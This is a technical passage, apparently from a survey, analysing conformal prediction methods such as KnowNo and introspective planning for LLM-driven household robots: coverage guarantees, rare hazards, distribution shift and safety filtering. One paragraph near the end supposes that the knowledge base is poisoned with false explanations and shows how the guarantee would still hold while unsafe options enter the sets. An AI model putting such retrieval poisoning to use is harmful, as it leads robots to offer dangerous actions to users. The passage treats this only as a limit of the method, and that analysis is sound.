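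For hazards, the reply holds only if the helper knows about the danger, can see the relevant object or gets a description that mentions it, pays attention to the question, and has a way to refuse. A cook standing at the counter usually meets these conditions, but a child or a remote operator reading a line of text may not.

The extra knowledge also makes it harder to say how a person should use a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a set is underdefined. Coverage is an average, so the helper can't infer from it how likely the set is to be right about the bowl in front of them. A helper who sees the gold rim can reasonably overrule the set, but the image study suggests that one who only has a feeling that the robot is wrong would often do better to trust it.

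Several helpers may know more than one. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) develops ways to use the prediction set to select a group of people to consult, and ways to combine their answers. It assumes that their answers are independent. If three helpers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in only about 0.7% of cases. But consulting more people protects against inattention far better than against missing information. If the question says "ceramic plate" and leaves out the rim, all three helpers will probably approve the plate.

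The reply fails when the person and the model have the same gap in their knowledge, which could be quite likely when owners calibrate their own home robots. An owner who believes any tray can go in the oven will label the plastic tray as acceptable in the calibration scenes, ask the robot to use it, and choose it when the robot offers a choice. Because the labels, the instruction and the answer all agree, coverage and task completion can both look excellent even though the tray melts.

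## Rare hazards, changed conditions and failures outside the language model

Even with careful annotators and attentive helpers, the 85% is an average over scenarios. A robot can reach it by doing very well on requests for drinks and badly on those that involve an oven.

Take 1,000 instructions, of which 5% involve a hazard, and suppose the prediction set never contains the correct plan in those cases:

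| Scenes | Number | Correct plan in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Hazardous | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 85.5% |

The guarantee holds, and correct calibration can produce this result. About 20 of the 400 calibration scenes would be hazardous. If the model scores the correct plan near zero in all 20, those scenes have the 20 largest values of κ. The cut-off is the 341st smallest value, so 59 values can lie above it. The hazardous scenes account for 20 of these, and the cut-off therefore comes from an ordinary scene.

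In general, if hazardous scenes make up a share w of all scenes, the guarantee implies only that

coverage in hazardous scenes ≥ 1 − ε/w.

With ε = 15%, this limit is positive only if hazards appear in more than 15% of instructions. If they appear in 30%, the limit is 50%.

Low coverage in a small group is quite plausible. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) gives one reason: a model's training data may contain few such cases, making the model less accurate on them. A language model's training data probably contains far more about fetching drinks than about melamine plates in microwaves.

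In the safety-critical collection that Liang and colleagues assembled, KnowNo's sets contained the correct plan 83% of the time, so the evidence so far is better than the worst case. But this figure is also an average, taken over three types of scenario. If the types were equally common, the sets could have contained the correct plan every time for two types and only 49% of the time for the third, which might be the requests a robot should refuse.

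### Coverage in every single scene

A stronger guarantee would hold for each scene x separately:

P(correct plan is in the set, given that the scene is x) ≥ 1 − ε.

This is *conditional coverage*. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains how it differs from marginal coverage with the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far their blood pressure will fall. With 95% marginal coverage, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right often enough for older patients. With 95% conditional coverage, it must also be right for at least 95% of patients under 25.

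No method can provide useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method achieves conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every point, except points that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the resulting prediction set as trivial.

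Suppose a robot choosing among five options encounters a scene with a white plate that has a thin gold rim, and no calibration scene was exactly like it. Without an assumption that similar scenes have similar answers, the calibration data give no information about this scene, and any of the five options could be correct. To cover the correct option at least 85% of the time, whichever it is, the method has to include each of the five options, even the dangerous ones, at least 85% of the time.

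A less ambitious target is 85% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of scenes. Barber and colleagues show that ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if the engineer replaces ε with ε × δ. Misses would then make up at most a share ε of a group of size δ, even if they all fell in that group.

Guaranteeing 85% coverage in any group that makes up 5% of scenes requires overall coverage of 99.25%, because the overall miss rate can be at most 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. With 400 calibration scenes, the cut-off moves from the 341st smallest value of κ to the 398th, and the robot would probably ask about nearly everything. Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do essentially better, measured by the expected length of its intervals, if it must guarantee this coverage in every group of that size.

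### A separate threshold for hazardous scenes

An engineer can do better by using *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which divides the calibration scenes into groups chosen in advance and computes a threshold for each one. For a kitchen robot, one group might contain every request that involves an oven, microwave or stove, and the other everything else. When someone asks the robot to use the oven, the software applies the first group's threshold.

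*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof, which applies the usual rank argument within one group. If the heating scenes are exchangeable with each other, coverage in those scenes is at least 1 − ε, and the same argument gives this bound for all the other scenes.

The drawback is that each group needs enough examples of its own. Suppose the engineer wants 99% coverage in heating scenes and has 98 of them. The usual formula gives 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, so the threshold should be the 99th smallest value of κ. There are only 98 values, so the threshold is infinite and every option stays in the set. With 99 scenes, 100 × 0.99 is exactly 99, and the threshold is the largest value. A group therefore needs at least 99 examples for a finite threshold at ε = 0.01.

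If 5% of instructions involve heating, an engineer who samples at random needs about 1,980 scenes to find 99 that involve it. Labelling all 1,980 would take over seven hours at the speed of Ren and colleagues' annotators. The method that protects every 5% group would need slightly more scenes (at least 1,999) for the same 99% coverage, and it would enlarge the sets in all scenes. Separate thresholds enlarge them only where the engineer has asked for more coverage. The engineer can also save work by deliberately collecting heating scenes, provided they resemble the ones the robot will meet.

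An ordinary calibration set of 400 scenes contains about 20 heating scenes, which is enough to set a threshold for 85% coverage but not enough to achieve that coverage reliably. If the scenes are independent draws and the scores have no ties, about one in 28 samples of this size would give a threshold with less than 70% coverage in heating scenes.

Mondrian groups also cannot overlap, so a request to dry a phone in the oven cannot belong to both a heat group and an electronics group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that Barber and colleagues' method for groups chosen in advance can be computationally infeasible and far too cautious, and proposes a method that allows overlaps. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows overlaps, and extends to groups whose membership is uncertain. This could help a robot whose camera cannot tell whether a bowl is metal,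 but the theory assumes that the probability of its being metal is already known.

A stricter target for heating scenes makes the robot ask more often about ovens and microwaves, which seems right. Like any reduction in ε, it can also add dangerous options to the robot's questions. Coverage is still an average over all heating scenes, so if melamine plates appear in fewer than 1% of them, the sets could omit the correct plan every time a melamine plate appears and still reach 99% coverage.

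### A wrong drink counts as much as a fire

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent description of the threshold that shows how conformal prediction treats different mistakes. For each possible cut-off, the software counts the calibration scenes in which the set would miss the labelled plan. It then chooses the highest cut-off on the model's scores for which

(number of misses) / N ≤ ε − (1−ε)/N.

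With N = 400 and ε = 15%, the right-hand side is about 14.8%, which allows 59 misses. Each miss counts the same, whether it would lead the robot to bring a Sprite instead of a Coke or to put a metal bowl in the microwave.

Suppose a wrong drink costs $1 and a kitchen fire costs $20,000. If the robot misses the correct plan in 150 of 1,000 instructions and each miss leads to a wrong drink, the total cost is $150. If one of those misses causes a fire instead, the total is $20,149, but the coverage is the same. Some conformal methods weight losses by harm, but KnowNo counts every miss equally.

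Engineers who design safety systems for machines work with much smaller error rates. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, covers functions such as stopping a machine in an emergency or cutting its power when someone opens a gate. At performance level d, on a scale from a to e, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation, which is more than a century.

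A robot that receives 20 instructions a day and misses the correct plan in 15% of cases has one miss every eight hours on average. This is 125,000 times the limit on dangerous failures for level d, but the ratio does not measure how dangerous the robot is. Most misses may cause only a minor inconvenience, such as cold soup. Under the standard, a dangerous failure is one that would stop a safety function from working when someone needed it, and even that hurts nobody if an engineer repairs the fault in time.

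Meeting level d would not make the robot's plans safe either. A working emergency stop won't keep the robot from microwaving a metal bowl unless somebody presses it. Under the standard, engineers choose the required level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm, whereas KnowNo applies the same ε whether a task involves a drink or an oven.

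The two numbers are also based on different evidence. Engineers estimate hardware failure rates largely from data on components and from how the circuit behaves when one of them fails. For a planner, 400 labelled scenes are far too few to establish a one-in-a-million error rate. Establishing it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

### When the kitchen changes

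The guarantee assumes that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. A change in how often people make each kind of request is enough to break that assumption. In the example at the start of this section, coverage was 90% in ordinary scenes and zero in hazardous ones. If the owner takes up baking and hazardous scenes rise from 5% to 20%, overall coverage falls from 85.5% to 72%, although the robot handles each type of scene as before.

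Separate thresholds protect against this kind of change, because if coverage is at least 85% in each group, it is at least 85% in any mixture of them. That guarantee may not hold when the scenes within a group change, for instance when the household buys its first air fryer.

The language model may change too. The threshold depends on one model's scores, so after an update the engineer has to rescore the calibration scenes and compute a new threshold. If the new model generates different candidate plans, somebody has to label those as well.

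Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, again with a target of 85%. The table compares the results with those from the original kitchen test of 200 scenes.

| Language model | Correct plan in the set, original test | Correct plan in the set, novel scenes | Asked for help, original test | Asked for help, novel scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
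| GPT-4 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 61.0% |

With GPT-3.5, coverage was five points below the 85% target, but a planner whose true coverage was exactly 85% would score that low in about one in ten tests of 100 scenes. With GPT-4, coverage matched the target exactly. That is encouraging, but no theorem guaranteed it, because the new scenes were not exchangeable with the calibration scenes.

With GPT-3.5, the robot asked more questions in the novel scenes, yet its prediction sets contained the correct plan slightly less often, so the number of questions would have been a poor warning sign. The test was also fairly mild, because the novel scenes were still text descriptions written for the same kind of planner. A move to a real home would probably change more than the objects and the wording.

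### Long routes and people who react to the robot

A robot that follows directions through a building makes a series of choices, and each one affects what it sees next. *ENCP* examines what happens if an engineer calibrates on individual steps as though they were unrelated. At each step, the robot either moves to a nearby viewpoint or stops. With a navigation model called DUET, the same type of score as KnowNo's and a 90% target, the sets contained the right choice in only 85.4% of steps. The test used buildings the model had not seen, which may explain some of the shortfall.

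ENCP instead computes one number for each route. For every step it takes

(1 − probability of the right move) / (2 − highest probability of any move),

and it keeps the largest value along the route. The threshold comes from these route values in the usual way. The denominator is larger when the model is less sure of its favourite move, which lets more moves into the set. If whole routes are exchangeable, the sets contain the right move at every step in at least 1 − ε of routes. KnowNo's use of the lowest score in a task follows the same idea, and ENCP extends it to routes of different lengths.

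When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When calibration used familiar buildings and testing used unfamiliar ones, route coverage was below the target in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Coverage of individual steps stayed above its target, and for DUET it was 96.5%. Both can be true because the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of steps. If a route had ten independent steps with 96.5% coverage each, the sets would contain the right move at all ten only about 70% of the time.

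With the higher step coverage, DUET's average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7. In a simulation, DUET reached its goal in 71.2% of routes without help and in 91.1% when it asked for help whenever more than eight moves remained in the set. The simulated helper knew the whole map and never made a mistake. Each answer changes what the robot sees next, so *ENCP* does not claim that its coverage guarantee applies to the assisted routes.

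Other people may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car driving near a pedestrian. Conformal prediction can use recordings of pedestrians to find a radius around the predicted path that the pedestrian will stay within at a chosen rate. If the radius is small, the car can drive faster or pass closer. But a pedestrian may react differently to a faster car than to the one in the recordings, so the radius may be too small.

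Their method changes the car's plan in stages:

1. The car starts with a radius known to be safe, for example 2 metres.
2. It drives with the resulting plan n times, and the software calculates a new radius q from the pedestrians' movements.
3. Before the car adopts a new plan, the software adds an allowance for how much the pedestrians might react to the change.

The new radius has to be at least

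q + β × (largest change in the car's controls),

where β limits how strongly a change in driving can affect a pedestrian's path. If q is 1.2 metres and the allowance is 0.3 metres, the car can reduce its radius from 2 metres to 1.5. The software then repeats the process with new recordings.

This guarantee is closer to what people mean by safety than KnowNo's is, because it concerns the distance between the car and the pedestrian. It needs a trustworthy value of β and a safe starting radius, however. It also needs a lot of data, because step 2 uses a stricter error rate,

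ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration sample. With ε = 15% and δ = 1%, this is positive only if the car drives at least 103 times with each plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

This seems hard to apply to conversations in a kitchen, because there is no obvious equivalent of β for how people talk to a robot. After a month of questions about bowls, one owner may start giving precise instructions, while another may stop reading the questions and accept the first option. Either change would make the old calibration scenes less representative.

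### From a correct plan to a finished task

A robot with the right plan still has to find the right bowl and carry it without dropping it. Ren and colleagues tested the whole process with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where its tasks included picking objects up from a counter, putting them in a drawer and sorting rubbish into bins. They also tested a fixed arm that sorted toy food.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed |
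|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% |
| Kitchen, never asking for help | none | 62% | 51% |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. It failed 13% because the plan was wrong and 11% even though the plan was right. Nearly half of the failures therefore occurred outside the part of the system that conformal prediction had calibrated.

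The robot completed about 87% of the tasks for which it had a correct plan (0.76/0.87). At that rate, it would need a correct plan 97% of the time to complete 85% of tasks, so the engineer would have to reduce ε from 15% to about 3% and accept more questions. If the robot completed fewer than 85% of the tasks for which it had a correct plan, no choice of ε would raise overall completion to 85%. The food-sorting arm did much better. It had a correct plan in 38 of 50 trials and completed 37 of those tasks, so the share of correct plans that fail depends heavily on the equipment and the task.

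Ren and colleagues say the primary limitation of their work is its reliance on accurate scene descriptions and successful execution. They hope to include the uncertainty of the camera system and motor controls in future calibration.

Suppose the camera software labels a metal bowl as plastic. The language model receives a description of one plastic bowl on the counter and gives a score of 0.95 to putting it in the microwave. The prediction set contains only that plan, which is correct for the kitchen as described, so the robot microwaves the metal bowl.

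An engineer could include some of these errors in the calibration by using descriptions from the robot's own camera and asking annotators to look at the real counter. An annotator would see that the "plastic" bowl is metal and mark "an option not listed here". The model would probably score that option low, so the example would have a large κ and push the calibration towards larger sets. But if the camera rarely makes this mistake, the average can hide it like any other rare hazard.

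The arm's failures also vary in severity, but a can that slips back onto the counter and a glass tray that shatters on the floor each count as one uncompleted task.

Conformal prediction can help with perception directly, although using one margin for every situation has the same weakness as using one threshold for every scene. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) tested path planners with poor sensor data. The laser scanner missed glass 18.8% of the time, other objects hid 57.5% of the obstacles, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted by about half a metre.

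With one fixed safety margin, the planner succeeded in 87.8% of trials and its paths were 12.2% longer. Kumar and colleagues then trained a small neural network to set the margin according to the surroundings. Success rose to 91.5%, and the paths were only 4.5% longer. The second planner spent 2.9% of its path within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, compared with 1.8% for the first, but it kept its distance at doorways and corners, where a collision was more likely. It still failed in 8.5% of trials, and none of those failures involved a language model.

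## Introspective planning: reasoning about safety before building the set

KnowNo asks the language model which option is correct without prompting it to consider hazards such as melting plastic. Introspective planning, which Liang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, has the model explain which options fit the instruction and which would be dangerous before it chooses. To guide this reasoning, the prompt includes explanations of similar tasks that people have labelled. The method doesn't require retraining the model, whereas Wang and colleagues retrain it to get smaller prediction sets.

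### From a bowl on the cooktop to a tray in the oven

On their conference poster, Liang and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks, a labelled one about a cooktop and a new one about an oven.

1. A person labels a training scenario. The instruction is "Put the bowl on the cooktop, please", and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The person marks every option that is both safe and compliant, which here means only the metal bowl.
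2. The model explains the label. Its prompt gives the marked answer and asks why it is right. The model writes that plastic is not safe for direct heating on a cooktop but metal is.
3. The software stores the scenario, the options, the label and the explanation in a *knowledge base*. It files them under an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
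4. A new task arrives: "Please bake some cookies for me!" There is an oven and a glass, a metal and a plastic tray. The software retrieves the three stored examples whose instructions are closest to this one.
5. The model reads the three examples, lists options for the new task and explains that plastic is unsuitable for an oven, while glass and metal are both valid choices.

The method has a direct version and a conformal one. In the direct version, the model then lists all the options it considers valid. Here it lists the glass and metal trays, so the robot asks the user, who chooses glass.

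In the conformal version, a further prompt contains the options and the explanation and asks for the correct option as a single letter. The software scores the letters as KnowNo does. Liang and colleagues give these scores for the cookies, with a cut-off of 0.15:

| Option | Score | Stays in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the metal tray in the oven | 0.58 | yes |
| Put the glass tray in the oven | 0.32 | yes |
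| Put the plastic tray in the oven | 0.04 | no |
| Turn on the oven with nothing inside | 0.03 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | no |

The robot again asks about glass and metal. The calibration uses KnowNo's formula with one addition, the explanation k that the model reads before it scores the options:

κ = 1 − f(intended plan, given the scene, the options and k).

A good explanation raises the score of the intended plan, which lowers κ. If this happens across the calibration set, the cut-off rises and fewer wrong options pass. On the kitchen tests, introspective planning had a higher cut-off than KnowNo at the same target, and its sets were smaller on average.

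The calibration scenarios must not also be in the knowledge base. If they were, the model could retrieve the same scenario it was being calibrated on, along with its answer, and would score the intended plan higher than it would in a new kitchen. The cut-off would then be too strict, and the coverage guarantee could fail. An engineer therefore needs two separate labelled collections, although the knowledge base can be fairly small. Liang and colleagues used 400 entries but found that about 100 were enough for the original kitchen tasks and about 200 for the tasks with added hazards.

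The software compares only the wording of the instructions, not what is on the counter. "Warm up the soup" will retrieve other requests to warm food, whether or not any of them involved a plate with a gold rim.

### Fewer questions, but not fewer unsafe actions

These are the results on Liang and colleagues' main test of 200 scenarios, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85% for the two conformal planners:

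| Planner | Unsafe option in the set | Set contains exactly the valid options | Robot asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 7.0% | 37.5% | 77.5% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 3.0% | 58.0% | 63% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 0.5% | 93.0% | 67.5% |

The conformal version of introspective planning most clearly improves on KnowNo by asking fewer unnecessary questions. It cut the overask rate, the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks a question, from 51.3% to 6.4%. These rates are consistent with 40 and 5 unnecessary questions on 78 unambiguous tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 40–63% and 2–14%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

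The robot also seems to have kept asking when it should. The conformal version asked 126 questions in total, 29 fewer than KnowNo. If it asked 35 fewer unnecessary questions, it must have asked about six more on ambiguous tasks.

The drop in unsafe contamination, from 14 sets to 6, is less certain. If the planners had faced separate samples of 200 scenarios each, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. They faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might give a clearer answer. Liang and colleagues also found less contamination at every target they tried with GPT-3.5, which suggests the improvement is real.

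The overstep rate, the share of confident cases in which the robot is wrong or overconfident, fell from 35.3% with KnowNo to 21.6% with introspective planning. The robot did not ask for help in 45 cases with KnowNo and 74 with introspective planning, and the closest whole number of oversteps is 16 for both. The number of oversteps therefore seems to have hardly changed. The rate fell because the robot acted alone more often, so someone who counts its mistakes each month might notice no improvement.

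The unsafe rate, which counts only unsafe actions the robot takes without asking, went slightly the wrong way with GPT-4 Turbo. This table gives the counts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Language model | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 of 200 (0.1–3.6%) | 3 of 200 (0.3–4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 200 (0.01–2.8%) | 0 of 200 (0–1.8%) |

Across both models, each planner took three unsafe actions in total. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1.5% and 1.0% would require about 7,700 scenarios for each planner. The test is too small to show that introspective planning makes the robot's unsupervised actions more dangerous, but it also gives no evidence that the method makes them safer.

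The contamination and unsafe rates together show that introspective planning improved on KnowNo by removing unsafe options from the robot's questions, where a person could have rejected them. With GPT-4 Turbo, 14 of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, and 12 of those led to a question. With introspective planning, 6 sets contained an unsafe option, of which 3 led to a question and 3 led straight to an unsafe action.

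How much this helps depends on the person. Let p be the chance that the helper picks an unsafe option when the question offers one. The total rates of unsafe actions are then

KnowNo: 1.0% + 6.0% × p

Introspective planning: 1.5% + 1.5% × p.

These are equal when p is one in nine. On these figures, KnowNo does slightly better with an attentive helper, and introspective planning does slightly better with a careless one. The counts are too small to locate the crossing point precisely. But a planner that asks fewer questions needs safer unsupervised actions to do better, and the test does not show that it had them.

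### The direct version did better without a guarantee

The direct version's sets contained the correct plan 96.5% of the time and an unsafe option in one of the 200 scenarios, so the robot could have acted unsafely on its own at most once. Calibration made introspective planning worse on the measures in the first results table, except that the robot asked for help slightly less often.

One likely reason is that the model has to answer with a single letter. A model that names its options directly can list both trays as valid. If it has to pick one letter instead, it might score glass at 0.90 and metal at 0.07 (invented numbers), and a cut-off of 0.15 would then leave only glass. Another possible reason is the 85% target, which allows the planner to miss the intended plan in 15% of cases, far more often than the direct version did.

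The lack of a theorem guaranteeing the direct version's coverage is less of a drawback than it sounds. If the 200 test scenarios are independent draws from one source, the test result implies with 99% confidence that the direct version covers at least 92% of such scenarios. Ren and colleagues accept the same 1% risk of an unlucky sample when they calibrate KnowNo. However, the direct version has no setting that lets the user adjust its coverage, whereas someone who wants 99% coverage from the conformal version can lower ε, which adds more options to the sets.

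The conformal version of introspective planning also has that drawback. On the tabletop tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, Liang and colleagues found that all three conformal methods they compared got sharply worse as the target approached 100%. A few confusing scenes lowered the cut-off so much that the sets became very large and included invalid options.

### How much the human labels contribute

The safety-critical collection, in which every scenario involves a hazard, is a harder test. Liang and colleagues report results on it for the direct version but not the conformal one. The table includes a rival method, Retrieval-Q-CoT, which also retrieves explanations of similar tasks. Its explanations come from a model that had to work out the answers without human labels.

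| Planner | GPT-3.5: correct plan in the set | GPT-3.5: unsafe option in the set | GPT-4 Turbo: correct plan in the set | GPT-4 Turbo: unsafe option in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 85% | 83% | 64% |
| Fixed examples, model reasons first | 55% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 51% | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96% | 5% | 93% | 6% |

The last two planners both retrieve examples and reason before choosing. They differ mainly in that a person marked the right answers for one of them, so the large gap between their results is good evidence that the labels matter more than the reasoning. With labelled examples, the older GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. A better model didn't reliably help without labels, and when the model reasoned from fixed examples, contamination rose from 34% with GPT-3.5 to 54% with GPT-4 Turbo.

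The sample may be smaller than the 200 scenarios Liang and colleagues describe. Every percentage they report for this collection is a whole number, but with 200 scenarios about half should end in .5. If there were only 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for the 6% would be roughly 2–13%, still far below KnowNo's 64%.

KnowNo's contamination rate was about nine times as high on the safety-critical collection as on the main test. If the same ratio held for introspective planning, the conformal version's rate would rise from 3.0% on the main test to about 27% on the safety-critical collection. For the direct version, the ratio predicts 4.6%, reasonably close to the 6% that Liang and colleagues measured. Even so, 27% is only a guess, and the 6% applies only to the direct version, which does not have the guarantee.

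The test measures whether the robot can look up known hazards more than whether it can recognise ones that nobody has labelled. The knowledge base and the test contain the same kinds of task, so a robot asked to put a tray in the oven may well find a nearly identical example with its answer. Giving a robot such examples is reasonable, since people also learn about ovens from being told.

Liang and colleagues tested unfamiliar objects and instructions only on the ordinary kitchen tasks. Introspective planning's share of exactly right sets fell from 94.5% to 84.0% with GPT-4 Turbo and from 78.5% to 73.0% with GPT-3.5, though it still outperformed the other methods. These tests did not count unsafe options, so the method's contamination rate on unfamiliar hazards is unknown.

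### What the theorem covers

Like KnowNo, the conformal version guarantees coverage of the intended plan. On their project page, Liang and colleagues describe this as a guaranteed probability that the robot will either do what the user wants or ask an appropriate question. Their poster makes a stronger claim that the theorem doesn't support, listing "Guarantee safety" among the method's features. The theorem doesn't quite support "appropriate" either, since a set with the metal and plastic trays would satisfy the guarantee and lead the robot to offer the user a tray that melts.

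Suppose someone replaced the explanations in the knowledge base with false ones in favor of using plastic trays for baking. If the engineer calibrated with the same false explanations, the proof would still hold, and the sets would still contain the intended plan at least 85% of the time. The model would probably score the metal tray lower, so calibration would lower the cut-off, and many more sets would include the plastic tray. Only the experiments provide evidence that the original explanations help with safety.

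The method accounts for safety through the labels in the knowledge base and the model's reasoning about them. The theorem uses different labels, which are the intended plans in the calibration scenarios. Those plans are generally safe too, because Liang and colleagues made safe execution the goal of the hazardous tasks, but the prediction set can still include unsafe options alongside them.

The model's explanation treats danger and failure to follow the instruction as separate reasons to reject an option, but the score combines them. For the cookies, the plastic tray scored 0.04 because it would melt, and turning on an empty oven scored 0.03 because it would bake nothing. An engineer could not set a stricter limit for melting trays than for empty ovens, because a single cut-off applies to both. If a stricter coverage target lowered the cut-off to 0.04, the robot would offer the user the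 plastic tray even though the model had just explained that plastic was unsuitable, because the software compares the option letters' scores with the cut-off and never checks them against the explanation.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their method cannot adequately separate uncertainty about safety from uncertainty about compliance, and that it cannot tell overconfident predictions from underconfident ones.

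### Covering the whole list of valid plans

Liang and colleagues' multi-label variant, which scores all 32 subsets of the five options, comes closer to a guarantee about safety. If G is the exact list of valid options, h is the model's score for a subset and L is the collection of subsets kept, the calibration score is κ = 1 − h(G), and the guarantee is

P(G is in L) ≥ 1 − ε.

For the cookies, G is {glass, metal}. The calibration uses labels that mark which options are valid, so for the first time the theorem is about a property that includes safety.

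The variant kept too many subsets to be useful, probably because only one of the 32 is right and each of the others has some chance of passing the threshold. If each of the 31 wrong subsets had a 5% chance of passing, independently of the rest, at least one would pass in about 80% of scenes. Even with a 1% chance each, at least one would pass in about 27%. Some wrong subsets are also hard to tell from the right one, {glass, metal}. Five differ from it by a single option, including {glass}, {metal} and {glass, metal, plastic}. A model that is slightly unsure about one tray will tend to give several of these similar scores, so a threshold low enough to keep the right subset will often keep similar wrong ones too.

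The robot asks a question if the prediction set contains even one wrong subset along with the right one. On the original kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, introspective planning still asked fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo and Retrieval-Q-CoT at targets between 70% and 95%, and it overstepped less at every target.

An engineer could also use the subsets differently, by looking for options that appear in all of them. If G is among the subsets kept, any option common to all of them must be in G. It follows that

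P(every option common to all the kept subsets is valid) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the method keeps {glass, metal} and {glass, metal, plastic}, the common options are glass and metal, both of which are safe. Ordinary prediction sets lack this containment property, which follows from the theorem that Liang and colleagues prove. They do not test it, and large collections would limit its use. For example, if the method keeps both {glass} and {metal}, the subsets have no option in common, so the robot has none to rely on. If the robot acts only when there is a common option, it is selecting cases, which weakens the guarantee in the same way as for single-option sets. "Valid" also still means valid according to the annotator.

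### Later tests and successors

Liang and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024 and last revised it a year later. Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of its safety tests, or a repeat with a language model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models probably know more about trays and ovens, so stored explanations may help them less. Explanations may also be less useful if models no longer act unsafely out of ignorance. In *SayDo*, when frontier models acted unsafely, they had usually pointed out the hazard first.

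Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, ran introspective planning on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They measured how well a planner's uncertainty matched its actual success, but did not measure safety. Their measure was a rank correlation, in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

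| Method | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Introspective planning | 0.030 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 |
| Asking the model whether the instruction is ambiguous | 0.433 |
| CURE, the new method | 0.454 |

Introspective planning came last of the methods tested, and its correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because its success rate was already high. A planner that is nearly always right has few failures for its uncertainty to predict. The result is still a concern if the robot is meant to ask before making its remaining mistakes, because on this test its confidence barely predicted which plans would fail.

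CURE is meant to separate the kinds of uncertainty that introspective planning mixes. It estimates whether the instruction is ambiguous (A, from 0 to 1), how likely the plan is to succeed (s) and how unfamiliar the task is (F). It measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on known tasks. A large gap between their outputs on a new task means the task is unlike those in the training data. The networks' input describes the scene and the plan as well as the instruction, so in principle CURE could detect an odd plate that introspective planning's retrieval would miss.

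CURE then combines the estimates into one number. With the settings that Yin and colleagues chose, the formula is

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × A) × s + 30 × F.

For a familiar task (F = 0) with a 95% chance of success, U is 0.05 if the instruction is clear and 0.62 if it is ambiguous. A designer can use the separate estimates to decide whether the robot should ask a question or stop.

None of the three estimates measures harm, though. The instruction "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" is clear, and the arm can easily carry it out. If the task is also familiar, U will be low unless the training data label a damaged microwave as a failure. Yin and colleagues also say that CURE needs training data for each set of tasks and that its numbers still need calibrating against actual success rates.

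Other recent work tries to learn what a particular user likes. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) introduces CLIPR, in which a language model interviews the user about example scenarios and then writes rules from the answers. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an average accuracy of 94.3% for CLIPR and 77.1% for "IP (full)", apparently introspective planning, on its page *Introspective Planning on KitchenAmbig (In-Distribution)*. This second-hand listing is weak evidence, and even if the figures are right, they do not measure safety, because a robot can correctly learn that its owner prefers the plastic tray even when using that tray is unsafe.

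A better test would count unsafe options and unsafe actions on tasks that Liang and colleagues did not write. The kitchen tasks in AmbiK, which Ivanova and colleagues published in 2025, would be a reasonable start because safety is the issue in about 155 of the 1,000 pairs. But an unsafe rate of 1.5% on those pairs would mean only two or three cases, so the test would compare how often unsafe options enter the sets more reliably than how often the robot acts on them.

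## Checking options for safety before putting them to the user

Introspective planning gives each option one score that combines danger with fit to the instruction. A designer can separate the two by having the software first remove options that aren't safe enough to consider, then determine which of the rest the user wants.

1. The planner lists candidate plans, as in KnowNo.
2. A safety check examines each plan in the current scene and removes the dangerous ones, however well they match the instruction.
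3. The language model scores the remaining plans by how likely the user is to want them, and the software keeps those that pass a conformal threshold.
4. The robot acts on what is left.
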